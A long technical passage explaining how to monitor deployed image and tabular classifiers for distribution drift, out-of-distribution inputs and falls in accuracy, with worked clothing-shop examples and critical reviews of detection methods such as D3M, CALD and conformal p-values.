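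Some delay remains, because a test that must keep its lifetime risk of a false alarm below 5% needs stronger evidence as time passes. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change. A CUSUM's delay does not grow this way, but it produces false alarms at a steady rate. If an alarm means that someone looks at 50 photographs, a CUSUM with one false alarm every year or two is the better choice. A martingale test makes more sense if an alarm takes the model out of service, or if many people check the monitor at irregular times.

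### Choosing the window

A longer window can detect a smaller change but takes longer to fill. At 1,000 pictures a day, the small clothing network takes 26 days to detect a 10% share of boots, while the invented detector takes less than five hours. If a sliding window always covers the last 26 days, older pictures dilute the new boots at first. Thirteen days after the boots begin to arrive, they make up only 5% of the window, and the small network's test has about a 45% chance of raising an alarm.

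No single window length suits every change. An operator can run a short window to catch sudden failures, such as a broken camera, and a long one to catch gradual changes, splitting the permitted false alarms equally between them. A CUSUM removes the need for a long window but still requires a value of k that fits the expected change. Windows should also cover complete cycles of normal variation. If the shop photographs shoes on Mondays and coats on Thursdays, daily windows will differ within each week even without drift.

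### Fixed or rolling reference

A monitor can compare current inputs with a fixed reference set from one point in time or with a rolling one, such as the previous week's inputs. A rolling set adapts to seasons, but it also adapts to slow drift, so the comparison can miss it.

Suppose the share of boots grows by a quarter of a percentage point each week. With 7,000 pictures a week and the invented detector, the flag rate rises by about 0.14 points each week, while chance alone moves the weekly difference by about 0.37 points. A weekly 5% test would raise an alarm about 10% of the time, compared with 5% without drift. After 40 weeks, a tenth of the pictures would show boots, but no weekly comparison would have looked remarkable. A comparison with a fixed reference week would show a rise of 3.5 standard errors by week ten.

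A fixed reference has the opposite fault, because every lasting change, even a harmless one, keeps registering as drift until someone replaces the reference. Malinovskaya and colleagues leave open when to update the reference set and how to keep unfamiliar inputs out of it. It is safest to keep a fixed set and replace it only after someone has examined the change and accepted it as normal. A rolling comparison alongside it can show whether a change was sudden. For seasonal stock, the shop could also use data from the same month of the previous year as a second reference.

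The held-out inputs in the reference set should preferably come from the deployed system, because a shop's live photos will probably differ from its training photos more than the two MNIST sets differ from each other.

### Correlated inputs

All the sample sizes above assume independent inputs, but suppliers tend to upload many photographs at once, taken with the same camera in the same light, and a camera on a car records nearly the same scene ten times a second. Rabanser and colleagues name correlation between neighbouring inputs as an open problem for their tests. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users of deployed language models also adapt to earlier answers, so one interaction influences the next.

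If inputs arrive in groups of m and any two flags within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the flag rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent inputs. With 20 pictures per upload and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 4.8. The 26,000 pictures give about as much information as 5,400 independent ones, so the small network would need about 126,000 instead.

Ignoring the correlation also produces extra false alarms. With the same factor of 4.8, a test that should raise a false alarm on 5% of days raises one on about 23%, or 83 days a year instead of 18. A CUSUM also raises too many false alarms, and martingale tests lose their guarantee, because the odds are no longer fair if the last picture helps to predict the next.

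One remedy is to change the unit of analysis. Hindy and colleagues treat each complete taxi run as one observation, and a shop could similarly use the average score of each upload. Another is to measure the variation directly, by computing the flag rate for each of 60 normal days and using the standard deviation of those 60 values in place of √(r(1 − r)/N). That standard deviation reflects both the correlation within each day and ordinary differences between days, but correlation from one day to the next still requires longer windows or a wider limit.

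## What a flag says about one prediction

After an alarm, someone will open the flagged pictures to find out which are actually unfamiliar. A signal that detects a change across thousands of pictures may be almost useless for judging individual ones, and simple arithmetic explains much of the difference.

### How often a flag is right

With an unfamiliar share p, a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, a detector flags p·t·N unfamiliar inputs and (1 − p)·f·N familiar ones in a window of N. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

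precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The small clothing network has t = 4.2% and f = 1.76%. With 10% boots, its precision is 0.0042 / (0.0042 + 0.0158), or 21%. In the test set, 42 of the 200 flagged pictures were boots. The other 958 boots, 96% of the total, went unflagged. Boots made up 9.8% of the unflagged pictures, compared with 10% of all pictures, so the absence of a flag barely lowers the probability of a boot.

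Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If it flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs (t) and 5% of familiar ones (f), and 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, its precision is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%. About five out of six flags fall on familiar inputs, because there are 99 times as many of them.

Dividing the unfamiliar flags by the familiar ones gives a form that is easier to work with:

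odds after a flag = odds before it × t/f

The ratio t/f is 2.4 for the small network and 19 for the better detector. When 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are 1 to 99 before a flag, so t/f must reach 99 for half of the flags to be right. For 90% of flags to be right, t/f must be 891. A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs could then flag only about one in 940 familiar inputs.

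The AUROC can make a detector's flags look more reliable than they are. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and its scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 5%, it catches 75% of the unfamiliar inputs. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, its precision is 13%.

### Why averaging does not help a single input

The flag on one picture is either 0 or 1. In the small network, its standard deviation is about 14 percentage points, far more than the 0.24 points that a 10% share of boots adds to the average. Over 26,000 independent pictures, chance differences mostly cancel out and the standard deviation of the average shrinks to 0.09 points, so the rise becomes visible.

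With a single picture, there is nothing to average, and running the network on it again normally produces the same activations. Averaging over several photographs of the same garment would help a little, but a coat with an unusual cut looks unusual in all of them.

Combining different signals helps only if they make mistakes on different inputs. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and a score based on the largest softmax value on the same scale, then added them. On some networks, the sum detected texture images better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on two other collections.

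### Where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

A single score can still be decisive if familiar and unfamiliar inputs rarely receive the same values. Let g(s) be the density of score s among familiar inputs and u(s) its density among unfamiliar ones. The probability that an input with score s is unfamiliar is

p·u(s) / (p·u(s) + (1 − p)·g(s))

Where the two densities are equal, the probability stays at p. The co-activation counts of boots and other garments overlap over most of their range, so most counts don't determine whether an input is a boot.

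Some of this overlap comes from the network itself. Li and colleagues measured it on four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the last-layer embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A deployed monitor does not have the unfamiliar pictures in advance. The oracle still confused the two groups on new pictures from the harder collections. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an irreducible error for every signal that uses these embeddings.

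The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks is an extreme case. It classified those three classes with 95% accuracy, but the AUROC for detecting dogs was only 0.537. If the scores are bell-shaped, a detector that flags 5% of the familiar pictures would flag only about 6.5% of the dogs.

The second source of error is a poor choice of directions in the embedding. Only some directions distinguish a given kind of unfamiliar input, and the rest add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar pictures to pick the best directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on two others, so an operator who does not know which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive cannot pick the best directions in advance.

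Both errors fall slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, and even the largest, pre-trained on internet-scale data, had an irreducible error above 5% on unfamiliar classes from the wider ImageNet collection. By the bell-curve calculation above, if 1% of inputs came from unfamiliar classes, the oracle's precision would be at most about 13%. Real detectors did worse than the oracle.

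More training data from familiar classes does not remove the problem either. In a test of a method that measures uncertainty about a network's weights, that uncertainty shrank and detection got worse as the training set grew. More images of dogs and trucks can reduce uncertainty about the weights that separate the two without teaching the network anything about a third class.

Output-based signals have a related weakness, because they measure uncertainty about which familiar label is right. Familiar photographs that show objects from several classes make a network uncertain, and they were hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones (AUROC about 0.6). Conversely, the networks were as confident about striped textures as about familiar pictures.

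Training a network with an "other" class helps it recognise some unfamiliar inputs, but not all. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Similarly, a shop could train an "other" class on boots and still miss the next new product.

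"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle is linear and uses only the last hidden layer. A more flexible classifier might find a boundary that the oracle misses, and an earlier layer may still hold a distinction that the last one has lost.

### What can be proved

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. The answer depends on the supports of the two distributions, the regions where familiar and unfamiliar inputs can occur. If the supports overlap, the same input can come from either group, and a perfect detector is generally impossible.

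Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have disjoint supports, no algorithm that learns from familiar examples can tell them apart in every case. However many examples it has seen, a point between two of them could belong to the familiar region or to a small pocket of unfamiliar inputs, because the examples fit both possibilities.

The problem is solvable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The algorithm can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false positive rate falls towards zero as the training set grows. For any chosen error rate, a fixed number of examples is enough if the familiar region also has a known maximum size. Otherwise, the number needed can depend on the distribution.

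Learning is also possible without the gap if the supports are disjoint and there is a known limit on how fast the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs changes from point to point. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind.

These results apply to the space in which the monitor measures distance. The guarantee does not cover a monitor that uses the three-class network's embeddings, because the embeddings of cats and dogs overlap, even though the photographs themselves may well be separated. The operator also has to know τ and cannot determine it from familiar examples alone.

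### Detectors that report strong separation

Papers on some detectors that use activations nevertheless report very good results on single inputs. Most image benchmarks set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, called FPR@95. So f is 5% and t is one minus FPR@95.

*HAct* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) describes each input by activation histograms. To compute one, the monitor multiplies the values entering a layer by the layer's weights and records how the sizes of these products are distributed. It stores an average histogram for each class and flags an input if its histogram in any chosen layer is too far from the average for the predicted class.

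On a network trained on ImageNet-1k, this method missed 0.03% of the unfamiliar images, while the best earlier method in the comparison missed 20.7%. The unfamiliar images came from four collections: one of plants and animals, two of scenes and one of textures. The method's settings were chosen by comparing results on these same images. One setting is a cut-off for ignoring products close to zero. In the convolutional layer, any cut-off from 0.0001 to 0.01 gave the same 0.03% miss rate, but without a cut-off the method missed 23%.

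Another test used classes much closer to the training data. A small network learned eight of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and then received the other two, deer and ships. Using only the last layer, the method had an AUROC of 0.67 and detected 18% of the unfamiliar pictures. Adding an earlier layer raised these figures to 0.94 and 76% at the best setting, which was again chosen using the test pictures. This is encouraging, but it covers two classes and one small network. If 1% of incoming pictures were unfamiliar, only 13% of the flagged pictures would be unfamiliar, even with 76% detection.

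*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) measures how often training inputs put each unit in about the same state as the current input does. A unit's state combines its activation with its influence on the network's confidence. The method divides the possible states into intervals and gives a unit a high score if many training inputs fell into the same interval as the current one. It then averages the scores within each layer and adds up the averages from several layers. A low total indicates an unfamiliar input.

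The method's average AUROC was 0.946 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, 0.870 with CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 0.953 with ImageNet-1k. The unfamiliar images in these main tests came from collections that the benchmark classifies as far from the training classes, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The AUROC varied widely between these collections. With CIFAR-100, it was 0.93 for handwritten digits but 0.73 for photographs of scenes, on which a plain nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.79.

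Both methods improved greatly when they used more than one layer. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC of activation coverage rose from 0.58 with the last block of layers to 0.85 with the last two. An error that is irreducible using only the last layer may therefore be avoidable using other layers. This is still uncertain, because *Mysteries of the Deep* found only marginal and inconsistent gains from single inner layers.

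### Recognising the collection instead of the novelty

Familiar and unfamiliar benchmark images often come from different collections, with different cameras, subjects and selection rules. A detector can do well by learning what one collection looks like. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect by training detectors on examples of unfamiliar images and comparing two tests. The usual test uses new images from a collection the detector has already seen, while the stricter test uses a collection that is entirely new to it.

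| Familiar data | Detector | AUROC, collection seen | AUROC, collection new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | No fitting | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet-1k | Linear, fitted to embeddings | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | No fitting | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear, fitted to embeddings | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet-1k, about three quarters of the apparent improvement disappeared when the detector was tested on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the unfitted one. A shop that fits a detector to boots should therefore test it on a different withheld class, such as shirts, not just on other boots.

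Limited tuning did much less damage. When Lee and Kang tuned a single constant on the benchmark's validation collection, the result carried over to the test collections without loss. This counts in favour of activation coverage, whose settings Liu and colleagues chose on separate validation images. However, they tuned several settings per layer, and their validation images for ImageNet-1k came from one of the three test collections.

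The unfitted detector in the table divides the normalised Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class by the variance of the distances to all classes. It needs no unfamiliar examples, and it beat the normalised distance alone on 16 of 17 networks. A team that already computes that distance can add this version with almost no extra work.

### The latest results near the training classes

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the differences between collections by taking unfamiliar images from ImageNet-1k itself. Some mislabelled images in ImageNet-1k's validation set show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. Annotators checked 2,597 candidates and kept 655 for which they could agree on a specific outside class.

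The study ran 21 detectors, including activation coverage, on eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best combination of detector and network detected 35.6% of the 655 images. It used a variant of the normalised Mahalanobis distance, and detectors of that family came first on six of the eight networks. The study also tested models that compare images with text, and no combination across all the models detected more than 49%.

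With 655 images, the 95% margin of error on the 35.6% is about 4 percentage points. These images are also unusually hard, because each had misled the people who built the collection. New products in a shop would probably be easier to detect on average.

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives results on the more common test collections and claims the best published performance on the ImageNet-1k benchmark with one network. The table lists these results alongside the best one from Rozumnyi and colleagues, with precision calculated at a 1% share.

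| Unfamiliar images | Relation to the training classes | Detected at f = 5% | Precision at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 30% | 5.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 36% | 6.7% |
| NINCO | Near | 58% | 10.5% |
| Textures | Far | 57% | 10.3% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 74% | 13.1% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 85% | 14.6% |

The two studies use different networks, so the rows cannot be used to rank the detectors. Access to text does not obviously help either. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) compares each image with the names of familiar classes and with a list of other words. It detected 30% of the images in SSB-hard and 39% of those in NINCO.

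The last column also shows a limit of the benchmark. When 1% of images are unfamiliar, a detector that catches all of them at a false positive rate of 5% has a precision of only 16.8%. For rare unfamiliar inputs, it is more useful to measure how many a detector catches when it flags one familiar input in a thousand, which FPR@95 does not measure.

### Unfamiliar and wrong

A flag may be more useful to an operator who cares about wrong labels, whatever their cause. In the small clothing network, the 200 flagged pictures include 42 boots, all mislabelled, and about 27 misclassified familiar garments (the published averages are rounded). About 35% of the flagged pictures therefore have the wrong label, compared with 20% of all pictures, though most flagged pictures are still labelled correctly.

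Predicting errors on familiar inputs is harder than detecting new classes, because correct and incorrect predictions come from the same kinds of input. In the experiments described earlier, the stored on/off patterns and the Mahalanobis distance detected some of these errors, but missed most of them at a useful level of precision.

In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J (2026) trained a second network, the monitor, to predict the errors of a first one. The first network classifies CIFAR-10 pictures with 94% accuracy. The monitor treats the activations at five points in the first network like a sound signal and measures how much they vary at different frequencies and scales. It learned from correct and incorrect predictions, and later also from pictures with added noise, rotations or alterations meant to cause mistakes.

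The average AUROC over three training runs was 0.79, but the individual runs scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one of the three monitors was no better than chance. A team would need labelled mistakes to find out whether its own monitor was better than chance. The evaluation covered only mistakes on familiar pictures, so it doesn't show how the monitors perform on unfamiliar inputs, whether close to the familiar ones or far from them.

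The higher figures may also be unreliable. The largest softmax value reached an AUROC of only 0.505, which would mean the network was about as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. That would be unusual for a network with 94% accuracy and suggests a fault in the comparison. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.327, so its sign may be reversed. The training and evaluation examples both came from the validation set, and any overlap between them would inflate the result.

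The proposed explanation for the errors has little support either. The difference in frequencies between successive layers was only 1.9% larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54. Removing the frequency analysis from the monitor raised its AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958. With a smaller network, the monitor scored 0.519. Until someone repeats the experiment with working baselines and separate test data, an operator has no good reason to trust this monitor to detect single errors.

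### Conformal p-values

An operator can control how many normal inputs are flagged, even without being able to make individual flags reliable. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran et al., 2021) compares an input's activations in each layer with those of normal inputs that received the same label. It converts the comparisons into p-values and combines them into one score. It then sets the threshold using normal inputs that the network did not train on, so that a chosen share of them is flagged.

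A conformal p-value turns this kind of threshold into a guarantee. The operator first scores n familiar inputs that neither the network nor the monitor has used, called the calibration set. For a new input with score s,

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

Suppose 9 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input. Counting the new input itself, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. An operator who flags every input with a p-value of at most α therefore has a false positive rate of at most α, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

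The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With α = 5% and 1,000 calibration inputs, the actual rate for one set usually lies between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The guarantee also requires that the distribution of familiar inputs stays the same. If bags have high scores, a sale that increases their share of the inputs can invalidate it. Computing p-values separately for each predicted label reduces this problem, but each label then needs its own calibration inputs.

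The probability that the input is unfamiliar depends on p and on how unfamiliar inputs score, so, as with any p-value, 1% does not mean that this probability is 99%.

To control the share of false flags, the operator needs to look at a whole batch of inputs. Given a limit q on that share, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the batch's m p-values is at most q·k/m, then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. With conformal p-values from independent inputs, the expected share of familiar inputs among the flags is at most q.

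However, the procedure detects fewer boots. If the detector with t = 95% and f = 5% has bell-shaped scores and receives a batch of 10,000 pictures with 100 boots, it flags 95 boots and 495 familiar garments at the ordinary threshold. With q = 10% and a large calibration set, the procedure flags about 52 boots and 6 familiar garments. Precision rises from 16% to about 90%, but the detector misses nearly half of the boots.

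The calibration set has to be large enough to produce very small p-values. With 1,000 calibration pictures, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. The procedure would flag nothing unless at least 100 pictures in the batch outscored every calibration picture. In this example, typically only about 60 would, so the shop would usually get no flags.

No calibration set would be large enough for the small clothing network, because its signal takes only two values and every flagged picture therefore has the same p-value of about 1.8%. With 200 such pictures in a batch of 10,000, the procedure flags them only if the operator accepts a q of at least 88%.

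### Uses that tolerate error

A flag with low precision can still save work. Suppose the shop's staff can check 1,000 pictures, and 10% of the shop's pictures show boots. About 100 of 1,000 random pictures would show boots, compared with about 210 of 1,000 pictures flagged by the small network. To find 100 pictures of boots, the staff would check about 480 flagged pictures instead of 1,000 random ones. However, the network flags only 2% of pictures, so the shop would need 50,000 pictures to get 1,000 flagged ones.

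The gain from reviewing flagged pictures instead of random ones is larger when unfamiliar inputs are rare and the detector is better. With t = 95%, f = 5% and a 1% share, 1,000 flagged pictures contain about 160 unfamiliar ones, compared with 10 in a random 1,000. A precision of 16% is too low for acting automatically on each flag, but staff who review the flagged pictures find about 16 times as many unfamiliar ones for the same work. If the signal has more than two values, they can start with the highest scores.

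Suppose checking a picture costs c and a mislabelled boot costs L. A check that always finds the boot is worthwhile when the probability of a boot exceeds c/L. For the small network, that probability is 21% for flagged pictures and 9.8% for the others. The flag therefore changes the decision only when c/L is between 9.8% and 21%, where the shop should check only the flagged pictures. Below that range it should check every picture, and above it none. For the better detector at a 1% share, the range is wider, from 0.05% to 16%.

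A review queue should also include some pictures chosen at random. The small network flags only 4% of the boots, and these may be odd in ways that most boots are not. Random pictures show reviewers what the other boots look like. They can also reveal a new product that the signal never flags, just as the signal from a network trained on cats could miss dogs.

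## Finding out whether drift has lowered accuracy

An operator who has looked at the flagged pictures after a drift alarm knows that the inputs have changed and perhaps what is new among them, but not how many predictions are now wrong. Drift is harmful if it lowers the model's accuracy and benign otherwise. The size of the change does not reliably show whether the drift is harmful.

### Two shifts of equal size

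Suppose the shop photographs 10,000 items a month, including 1,000 bags and 1,000 shirts. Its network mislabels 1% of the bags, 33% of the shirts and 6% of everything else. These rates are invented, but they give the 8.2% overall error rate of the main clothing network. One month, a sale brings in 1,000 extra bags in place of other garments. In another month, the 1,000 extra items are shirts.

| | Normal month | Extra bags | Extra shirts |
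|---|---|---|---|
| Bags (errors) | 1,000 (10) | 2,000 (20) | 1,000 (10) |
| Shirts (errors) | 1,000 (330) | 1,000 (330) | 2,000 (660) |
| Other garments (errors) | 8,000 (480) | 7,000 (420) | 7,000 (420) |
| Accuracy | 91.8% | 92.3% | 89.1% |

Both shifts replace a tenth of the pictures, but the bags raise accuracy by 0.5 percentage points and the shirts lower it by 2.7.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give the general rule. Let r be the number of times as common a given input and its label have become, and let ℓ be 1 if the model mislabels that input and 0 if it does not. Then

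fall in accuracy = average of (r − 1) × ℓ over the old data

Inputs that the model labels correctly have ℓ = 0, so only changes in the share of inputs it labels incorrectly affect the result. In the month with extra shirts, r is 2 for shirts, 0.875 for the other garments and 1 for bags. The extra shirts add 3.3 points (0.1 × 1 × 0.33), and the smaller share of other garments subtracts 0.6 points (0.8 × 0.125 × 0.06).

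The rule also implies that a shift that replaces a tenth of the inputs can't lower accuracy by more than ten percentage points, as long as the correct label for each input stays the same. The paper's limit is twice as high, which is looser than necessary. An estimate of the size of a shift therefore gives a worst-case fall in accuracy, which here is nearly four times the actual fall.

The same mismatch occurs in real data. The tabular study tested 14 datasets with tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Given labelled rows from a new table, such a network can classify unlabelled ones without further training. In one dataset, the task was to predict which people had high incomes, and the shifted data came from women, who were less likely to have them. Predictions of a low income were therefore right more often, and accuracy rose by 9.4 points.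 Of the 15 established detectors compared, 12 still raised an alarm in every run.

Drift tests can also miss a change that lowers accuracy. Classifiers make more mistakes on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs closely matched to CIFAR-10, than on CIFAR-10 itself. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) ran several drift tests on 50 of these new photographs at a time. With the false alarm rate set to 10%, one of these tests, a domain classifier, raised an alarm in only 4% of trials.

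In the extreme case, only the correct labels change. In the tabular study, Nguyen and colleagues swapped only the labels of ten datasets, and accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the datasets, their detector's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value. It rose on the tenth only because the sampling had also slightly changed the inputs.

They conclude that no statistic computed without labels can measure how much of a shift involves inputs the model gets wrong. That is certainly true if the correct label for a given input may change, but too strong if it does not.

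### What the old labels can still reveal

If each picture keeps its correct label, r depends only on the picture, and the operator can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, for example with a domain classifier. The network's errors on the labelled reference set are already known, so the operator can weight each reference picture by r and recompute the accuracy. In the month of the bag sale, each bag in the reference set counts twice and each of the other garments counts 0.875 times. This gives an accuracy of 92.3% without any new labels.

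This method fails for boots because the reference set contains none, so no weight can make it resemble the new inputs. The rule above excludes such cases. The method is also unreliable for products that appear in only a few reference pictures. If only three old pictures show backpacks and the shop now sells thousands, the estimate for backpacks is based on three labels.

Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors and track those predictions over time, which avoids estimating r. However, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that such label-free methods need assumptions about calibration that are hard to check, and that they typically need many samples. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

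In the clothing example, an error predictor that gives every picture an 8.2% chance of a wrong label is calibrated in a normal month, but it would also predict 8.2% in the other two months and miss the fall in accuracy caused by the shirts. A predictor that had learned the separate error rates for bags, shirts and other garments would get all three months right. The predictor therefore has to be calibrated within whatever region the inputs move to, not just on average. It can't learn the error rate for boots because it has no examples of them.

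Prinster and colleagues (2025) use weights of this kind in a martingale test. A rush of bags could trigger an alarm in an ordinary test. Here, the earlier inputs are weighted to match the current mix, so the extra bags count as expected. An alarm then points to a changed relation between inputs and labels, or to inputs outside the range of the old data. To detect a changed relation, the test needs the true labels of the new inputs. It may also raise no alarm over the extra shirts, because their number has changed but the network's error rate on shirts has not. A shop that cares about overall accuracy would still want to know that the extra shirts had lowered it.

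### Disagreement between models that fit equally well

Another approach is to compare the predictions of different models that fit the same training data, since many such models can exist. They agree on inputs for which the data determine the right answer, but can disagree on other inputs, where the deployed model's answer is partly arbitrary. If the models disagree more on new inputs than on familiar ones, the deployed model's accuracy may have fallen.

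D3M, the method in the 2025 study, avoids training many models. It gives the network a last layer that outputs a probability distribution over the scores for each input instead of fixed scores. For a batch of inputs, the monitor draws 5,000 sets of labels, measures how often each set disagrees with the network's normal predictions, and keeps the highest rate. It does this for 1,000 batches of held-out familiar inputs, then raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch exceeds a high percentile of the rates for those batches. The monitor needs no labels or training data after deployment.

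With the false alarm rate set to 10%, it detected three harmful shifts at the following rates.

| Inputs per batch | Heart patients, other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue images, another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

An operator should expect weaker results, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly for high detection on the shifted data, which an operator does not have in advance. They also discarded training runs whose false alarm rate on familiar data was 10% or more, and repeated the experiment until they had ten acceptable runs. An operator can do the same false alarm check before deployment.

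The largest test of D3M used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The network used about 900 features to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. In one experiment, the team trained the network on older records and tested it on half-year batches from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In another, the team trained the network on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in growing shares of patients over 85. Performance clearly fell, and every method detected the change.

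The age experiment is an easy case. About 0.8% of the younger patients died, compared with 7.8% of the oldest, so even a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 99.2% of the time for the first group and 92.2% for the second. The experiment with older records is more informative because it separates D3M from ordinary drift tests.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct labels stay the same. According to the theory, the method fails, however many inputs it receives, if the alternative models already disagree with the deployed one as much on familiar inputs as on new ones. The detection rate is then about as low as the false alarm rate. Such disagreement can occur when the deployed model was not very accurate to begin with.

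The paper also offers a proof that a large enough rise in disagreement implies a fall in accuracy. The proof applies only if disagreement rises by more than twice the share of inputs that the shift has replaced. This can't happen, because a shift that replaces 10% of the inputs, for example, can raise disagreement by at most ten points. High disagreement shows that the training data no longer determine the answer, but the deployed model may still be right.

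In practice, D3M draws a label for each input separately instead of measuring disagreement between whole models. In most of the experiments, the chance that a drawn label differs from the network's normal prediction is exactly one minus the network's confidence in that prediction. The highest of 5,000 disagreement rates therefore mostly reflects the average confidence in the batch, plus a margin for chance. When the network is confident in a wrong prediction, the drawn labels will usually match that prediction.

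CALD, the method in the tabular study, forces a disagreement instead. It retrains the last part of the network for 50 steps to keep labelling a small set of familiar rows correctly while changing its own predictions on the new batch. These goals conflict if the new rows resemble the familiar ones, so the error on the familiar rows stays high. If the new rows lie elsewhere, the network can meet both goals, and that error falls. An unusually low error on the familiar rows therefore triggers the alarm.

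This signal responds to unfamiliar rows whether or not the network labels them correctly. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it works for extreme shifts, but the condition in their proof did not hold on any of the ten datasets they checked, so the evidence for CALD is experimental.

### A fall in confidence

If a network is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so an operator can estimate a fall in accuracy by comparing confidence on recent inputs with confidence on labelled reference inputs. In the tabular study, the reference value is the average probability that the network gives to the correct label, and the recent value is the average probability that it gives to its top-ranked label. If the reference value is 92% and the recent value is 87%, the estimated fall is five percentage points.

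Nguyen and colleagues combined this estimate with CALD and raised an alarm only if both signals exceeded their thresholds. They report the averages for CALD alone and for the combination. The averages for confidence alone can be calculated from their results for each dataset.

| Alarm rule | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fall in confidence alone | 0.76 | 0.97 |
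| Both | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Requiring a fall in confidence before acting on a CALD alarm removes many of CALD's false alarms and reduces detection only slightly. The combination is less attractive to an operator who already monitors confidence. Adding CALD would lower the false alarm rate by seven percentage points but the detection rate by twenty. Monitoring confidence alone also takes far less compute, because it requires no retraining for each batch.

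This comparison classed drift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, a threshold based on a statistical bound for 1,280 samples rather than on what users could tolerate. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and confidence dropped sharply, so the confidence rule raised an alarm in every run. The study counts these as false alarms, but many operators would want to know about such a fall in accuracy.

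The main weakness of using confidence to estimate accuracy is that a network can be confidently wrong. Suppose boots make up 10% of the shop's pictures and the network misclassifies all of them, so accuracy falls from 91.8% to 82.6%. If its confidence averages 91.8% on familiar garments and 85% on boots, because it takes them for sneakers, overall confidence falls only to 91.1%. The estimated drop in accuracy is then 0.7 points, when the real drop is 9.2. Requiring a second signal to confirm an alarm makes this worse, because a small drop in confidence can then suppress a correct alarm.

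Adjusting the network's probabilities using held-out familiar pictures can correct general overconfidence, but it can't guarantee calibration on boots. The results in the table come from a single tabular model, and image classifiers may be worse calibrated. A fall in confidence is a good reason to collect labels, but steady confidence does not show that accuracy is unchanged.

### How many labels show a fall

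Labels settle the question, and a large fall takes surprisingly few. Suppose a network had an accuracy of 95% and the shop wants to know whether it has dropped to 90%. Its staff label a random sample of recent pictures and count the errors. The formula for flag rates from the drift tests also works for error rates. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the fall, the shop needs

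N = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 1.282 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05]² ≈ 220

labels. If each picture takes 15 seconds, that is just under an hour of work. If the original 95% comes from only 1,000 labelled pictures, its own uncertainty raises the number to about 265.

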